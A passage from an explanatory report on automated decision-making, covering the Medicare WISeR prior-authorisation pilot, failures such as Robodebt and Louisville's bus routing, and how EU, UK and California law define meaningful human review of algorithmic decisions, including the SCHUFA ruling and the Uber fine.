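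The best figures on waiting times come from a critic, Senator Maria Cantwell's office. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* presents an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, in which waits for procedures had grown from about two weeks to between four and eight. It also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old with severe back pain, whose request for an injection was refused in early March and approved at the end of the month, more than seven weeks after he first applied. The survey and Edgerly's case are credible evidence of delay, but Hanson points out that the letters from CMS don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

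In the first measured result, researchers from the University of Minnesota and Brown University found that procedures covered by WISeR fell by about 20% in the six states compared with other states, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Procedures that didn't need permission showed no significant change, so the new requirement probably caused the drop. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing procedures were wasteful or necessary.

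Some of these procedures may only have been delayed. If every patient waits four weeks longer than before, four weeks' worth of procedures moves from the first half of the year into the second, which reduces the total for the first 26 weeks by about 15%. Waits didn't grow that much everywhere, so delay probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Figures for a full year will be easier to interpret.

They should also allow a fair comparison, because CMS chose the six states so that it could compare each with similar states outside the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. In its Federal Register notice (2025), CMS cited an earlier requirement to get permission for routine ambulance rides, which didn't lead to more emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Those measures would miss much of the harm that doctors report from WISeR, since a patient can spend two months in pain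 at home without appearing in any of them.

It is still unclear what the AI contributes, because neither CMS nor the companies have published how often the software recommends refusal, how often clinicians disagree with it or how long they spend on a case. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the clinicians' review is a real check or resembles what reporters described at Cigna.

Congress has yet to stop the programme. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 2026) that CMS should have submitted WISeR to lawmakers before it took effect. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a proposal to repeal the programme. The temporary law that now funds it expires on 11 December 2026.

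### Comparing the causes

None of these failures came mainly from faulty calculation. Robodebt's software divided by 26 correctly, but the rule it used could not show what the government claimed it showed. AlphaRoute's program found a plan for Louisville with far fewer buses, but the objective, the assumptions about time and the missing data caused trouble. Zillow did have a forecasting problem, which was made worse because owners accepted the offers that were too high, and perhaps because managers wanted to buy more.

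Most of the organisations had people who could have intervened. District leaders in Louisville knew that buses would be late but had no finished alternative a few days before school started. Tribunal members in Australia could cancel one person's debt, but not the rule that had produced it. Cigna's doctors could approve any claim they were given but, if the reporting is right, didn't take the time to read the claims. Adding another reviewer would not have fixed any of these problems by itself.

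The failures also took very different lengths of time to come to light. The failure in Louisville was obvious by the evening of the first day. Zillow needed several months to learn what its houses would sell for. Robodebt lasted for years, partly because each person saw only their own letter and many assumed the government was right.

Case reports like these can't show how often such systems fail. Many school districts plan routes with software, and successful routing doesn't prompt an audit. Ten failures like Louisville's would be a 20% failure rate among 50 districts but only 0.2% among 5,000. Inquiries also examine failed projects much more closely than successful ones. The auditors in Louisville blamed a rushed schedule, and WISeR's launch was rushed too, but many successful projects may have been just as rushed. To learn whether rushing makes failure more likely, researchers would have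 to study successful projects as well as failed ones.

Inquiries usually don't show how well the previous method worked. In the Louisville audit, 95% of principals said in December 2023 that not all of their buses were there when the school day ended, but 77% said this had also been typical the year before, when staff still planned the routes themselves. Most of the principals also thought the new routing system was much worse. The district has no comparable GPS figures from the earlier year, so it can't say by how much.

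## What the law requires of human review

Laws on automated decisions distinguish software that makes a decision from software that advises a person who makes it. Someone who loses a job or is refused a loan may not notice the difference, but it can determine whether they may demand an explanation, object, or insist that a person review their case. These laws cover decisions about people. The sushi shop can let software order its trays without human review, but it would face legal duties if the software dismissed a waiter.

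A law that requires only a human signature is easy to satisfy. The doctors at Cigna signed every refusal but reportedly spent only 1.2 seconds on each. Courts and regulators have therefore had to specify what a reviewer must do before a decision counts as human.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It protects people from decisions based "solely" on automated processing of their data, if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them to a similar degree. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, and refusing an online loan application is a standard example of a similarly serious effect. Although the protection is worded as a right, the EU's highest court reads it as a ban that applies even if nobody complains.

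*€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a note by the law firm Mills & Reeve, lists three exceptions to the ban. An organisation may automate a decision about a person if doing so is necessary for a contract with them, if a law authorises it, or if they have explicitly consented. It must still protect the person's interests. Under the contract and consent exceptions, that includes letting them give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

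Most disputes are about the meaning of "solely" in Article 22. Regulators decided early on that a decision can be solely automated even if a person is involved. Otherwise, a company could escape the article by paying someone to press a button. Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, summarised the UK regulator's view that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers also need the authority to override the system, and confidence that nobody will penalise them for doing so.

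A reviewer's high rate of agreement with a system proves little by itself about whether they examine the cases. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98% of the time, and one who never reads the file agrees 100% of the time. Over 50 cases, the perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of finding nothing to override, which would make their records identical. The two reviewers become easy to tell apart only after a few hundred cases, so regulators also want evidence of what the reviewer did.

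### When a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the reach of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells this score to banks and other companies. A loan applicant rejected by a bank asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, calling the details a trade secret, and said that the bank had made the decision to refuse the loan.

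The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had only prepared the decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

A repayment score is a prediction because it names no action. But the court considered how banks used the score, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. Producing a prediction rather than a recommendation therefore gives no legal protection if everyone who uses the score treats it as an instruction.

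The court didn't specify what counts as "strongly". If one bank refuses 98% of applicants who score below a certain level, while another checks such applicants' payslips and refuses 60%, the same calculation by the same agency is probably an automated decision for the first bank's applicants but may not be for the second's. The agency can't tell which from its own files, so it has to learn how its customers use the score or assume that Article 22 applies.

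### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about this. The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped it.

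The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human rights organisation. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The French regulator, CNIL, which worked on the investigation, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions (*Automated decisions*, 2026). Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said in a statement that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in Ravia and Hammer, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, 2026). The word "first" matters because a driver whose account is blocked loses that income at once.

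Uber disputes part of this account. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The software flagged drivers for suspected fraud when, for example, they appeared to have taken a detour to raise the fare. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) adds that, according to Uber, the fraud suspensions ended in 2021 and the deactivations for low ratings in 2022. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

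Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of about five and excludes fraud suspensions, so it can't be used to determine how many people lost income. The size of the fine depends more on the company's size than on the number of drivers affected. European regulators can impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Uber would have been about €1.78 billion, and this fine is a little under half of that.

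The authority found no human review at all, so its decision is little help in determining how much review would have been enough. The appeal court may have to answer that question if it examines Uber's claim that people made the permanent decisions.

### Britain's right to challenge

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The UK regulator, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to automate significant decisions for more reasons, including their own legitimate interests. The old restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health or religion.

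In return, the new Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they want it, and let them contest the outcome. Mills & Reeve point out that Uber's process would not automatically have been legal in Britain, because a company that relies on its legitimate interests must have these safeguards in place.

Human review may come only after a decision has taken effect. Suppose software suspends a driver on Monday and a reviewer reinstates her on Friday. The British rules could allow this if the company informed her properly and the review was real, but she would have lost most of a week's income. EU law can also allow review afterwards, but only if the automated decision falls under one of the exceptions.

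The UK safeguards apply if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision. For human involvement to be meaningful under the ICO's draft guidance from March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should understand the system's logic, limits and risks, take into account the data behind the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The review has to come before the decision takes effect. (A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as announced in DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).)

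Human review also has to happen in every case. Checking a random sample can reveal how often a system is wrong, but under the draft guidance it doesn't count as meaningful human involvement in the unchecked decisions. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either. If a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning, the manager's review does count.

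Simple fixed rules are harder to classify. In the draft guidance's example, a business decides which payment cards it accepts and software applies the rule, so the business makes the decision. Robodebt also applied a rule set by people, but it calculated a separate debt for each person from their own income records. Under this guidance, a lawyer could argue that either the people who set the rule or the software made the decisions in a similar scheme.

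The ICO's guidance still seems to be a draft, although the regulator had planned to finish it in the summer of 2026. A statutory code that courts must take into account is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The code may also have to cover AI agents, which can take many small steps before anyone could identify a decision. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator asked for evidence on agents in October and mentioned human approval of high-risk actions as one emerging way to control them.

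### What employers told the regulator

Alongside the guidance, the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on hiring that draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. Most of them believed that their tools only supported decisions, according to DLA Piper's (2026) summary. The employers volunteered and the ICO didn't audit them, so the report can't show how common the practice is. Volunteers may be more careful than average, in which case the problem could be larger among other employers.

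The ICO found that the conflict between efficiency and human review was most noticeable when employers were rejecting applicants, largely because there can be too many to review individually. If 5,000 people apply for a job and software ranks them, a recruiter can spend ten minutes on each of the top 50 in just over eight hours. Reviewing all 5,000 this way would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The recruiter will therefore review only the top 50, and the software alone will reject the other 4,950.

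The regulator lets employers either review every candidate meaningfully or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. DLA Piper expects many employers to need the second option, which involves telling candidates how the software works and how its use could affect them, offering human review, and testing for bias. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) adds that the regulator expects monthly bias reviews, and that fully automated hiring remains much more restricted in the EU.

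The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, plans a coordinated action on recruitment in 2027. This should produce more evidence, and authorities with investigative powers may learn things that employers would not volunteer.

### EU rules that also cover recommendations

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system needs human oversight depends on what it is used for. The Act's high-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A system with one of these uses generally needs oversight even if it only advises a human decision-maker, though the Act exempts some systems that do minor preparatory work. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

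The developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, although experiments with warnings about AI errors have had mixed results. The Act covers more systems than the UK test but may demand less review of each decision, because with few exceptions it does not require a person to examine every case.

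The platform work directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, is stricter but covers only people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The staff who oversee the system must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the company may not punish them for doing so. Workers can also ask for a review of the decision and must get an answer within two weeks. An Uber driver could request that review without proving that the original decision was solely automated.

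Article 22 may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of circumstances in which organisations may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A bank with enough staff to read every loan application could then find it easier to justify using software alone. The change was still a proposal in December 2026.

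### California's test

California's privacy agency has adopted rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use it must comply by 1 January 2027. They have to notify people before using it, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

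California's rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test resembles the British one. An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that substantially helped a person to decide, but the agency dropped that part before adopting them.

In September 2026 California also passed a law against firing workers based on AI alone. How much it protects them will depend on what a manager has to do before a firing no longer counts as based on AI alone.

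### How a signature can remove protection

The table shows whether the special protections for automated decisions, or the AI Act's oversight duties, would apply when a lender's software recommends refusing a loan.

| Rules | Nobody looks at the case | A clerk approves without reading | A clerk studies the case and can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Yes | Yes, if someone can show it | Usually not |
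| UK, Article 22C | Yes | Yes, if someone can show it | No |
| California, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, if someone can show it | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the law, a clerk who doesn't read the file does not provide meaningful review. But the lender is the first to judge whether its own review is meaningful, and it has an interest in saying yes. If it does, the applicant may never learn how long the clerk spent on the file, what the clerk saw or how often clerks disagree with the software. All of this is in the lender's records, and the applicant would need it to show that the review wasn't meaningful.

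Courts can ease the problem by making the company prove that people really made the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court held that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. The drivers had to appeal to get this ruling, which few rejected job applicants would do.

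Genuine human review can leave rejected candidates with fewer protections than full automation would. Article 22C requires a British employer that automates its rejections to give candidates information and a chance to contest the result, but it does not require this of an employer whose recruiters study every file. Yet people in the hiring experiment with simulated AI largely reproduced its moderate bias. If recruiters behave the same way, a candidate rejected after careful review could receive nearly the same result as under full automation, without the protections of Article 22C. Discrimination law and general data protection rights would still apply, but the candidate may not know that an algorithm was involved.

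### Huq's duty to inquire

An older rule might fill part of this gap for decisions by British public authorities. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation should have to check the facts of the case and also find out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

The rule comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester, in the 1970s. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, which the previous council had agreed to replace. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the earlier plan because he doubted it could select pupils in time, particularly as teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to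 get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could manage without them, so he had not informed himself adequately.

Huq applies the same reasoning to software. Suppose a council's system marks a benefit claim as probably fraudulent, and an official stops the payments. The official may have read the whole claim but not know whether the system is right nine times out of ten or no more often than chance. In Huq's view, the more the decision relies on the recommendation, the more the authority needs to know about the system. An average accuracy figure might not be enough if the claim is unusual.

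The best reply is that courts enforce this duty of inquiry lightly. Authorities largely decide how much to inquire, and a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. Paul Craig, whose administrative law textbook Huq discusses, questions whether this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq answers that the existing standard can adapt, because when an official relies heavily on a system, information about its reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

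That may be right in a clear case, such as a council that bought a tool without asking for any test results. It is less convincing if the vendor promised 95% accuracy in a brochure, because a court might find it reasonable for the council to have relied on that. The duty also binds only public authorities, so it wouldn't help someone refused a job by a private employer. Still, an institution can do what the duty requires. A caseworker can't evaluate a model between two appointments, but the council can test it once and give the results to every caseworker.

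### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, objects to the whole approach of requiring human oversight. In a 2022 paper, he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such algorithms and concluded that most people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. He drew on research that had similar findings to the experiments on AI advice.

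Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm if the oversight doesn't work. A government that might have had to abandon an unreliable tool can keep it by promising that a person will make the final decision. The promise reassures the public, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker instead of the officials who bought the tool or the company that sold it. He would therefore require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before adopting it.

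The strongest argument for human review is that reviewers do more than catch statistical errors. If software suspends a driver for an unnecessary detour, she can tell a person that the police had closed the road, a fact that may be missing from the data. Reviewers can sometimes improve accuracy too. Some bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city apparently did better than the algorithm, and merchants improved the forecasts for new products. Where a tool is already in use, removing the reviewer but keeping the tool could leave people worse off.

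This reply rebuts the claim that people can never supervise algorithms, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence. The merchants and judges show that the value of review varies with the task and the person, so an agency can't assume that its own reviewers are effective. It can easily document their training, authority and access to the file, but reviewers with all three can still miss most errors. The agency could test them by mixing cases with known errors into their ordinary workload and counting how many of the errors they catch. This is feasible for benefit calculations, where the agency can work out the right answer afterwards, but much harder in hiring, because nobody knows how well a rejected candidate would have done the job.
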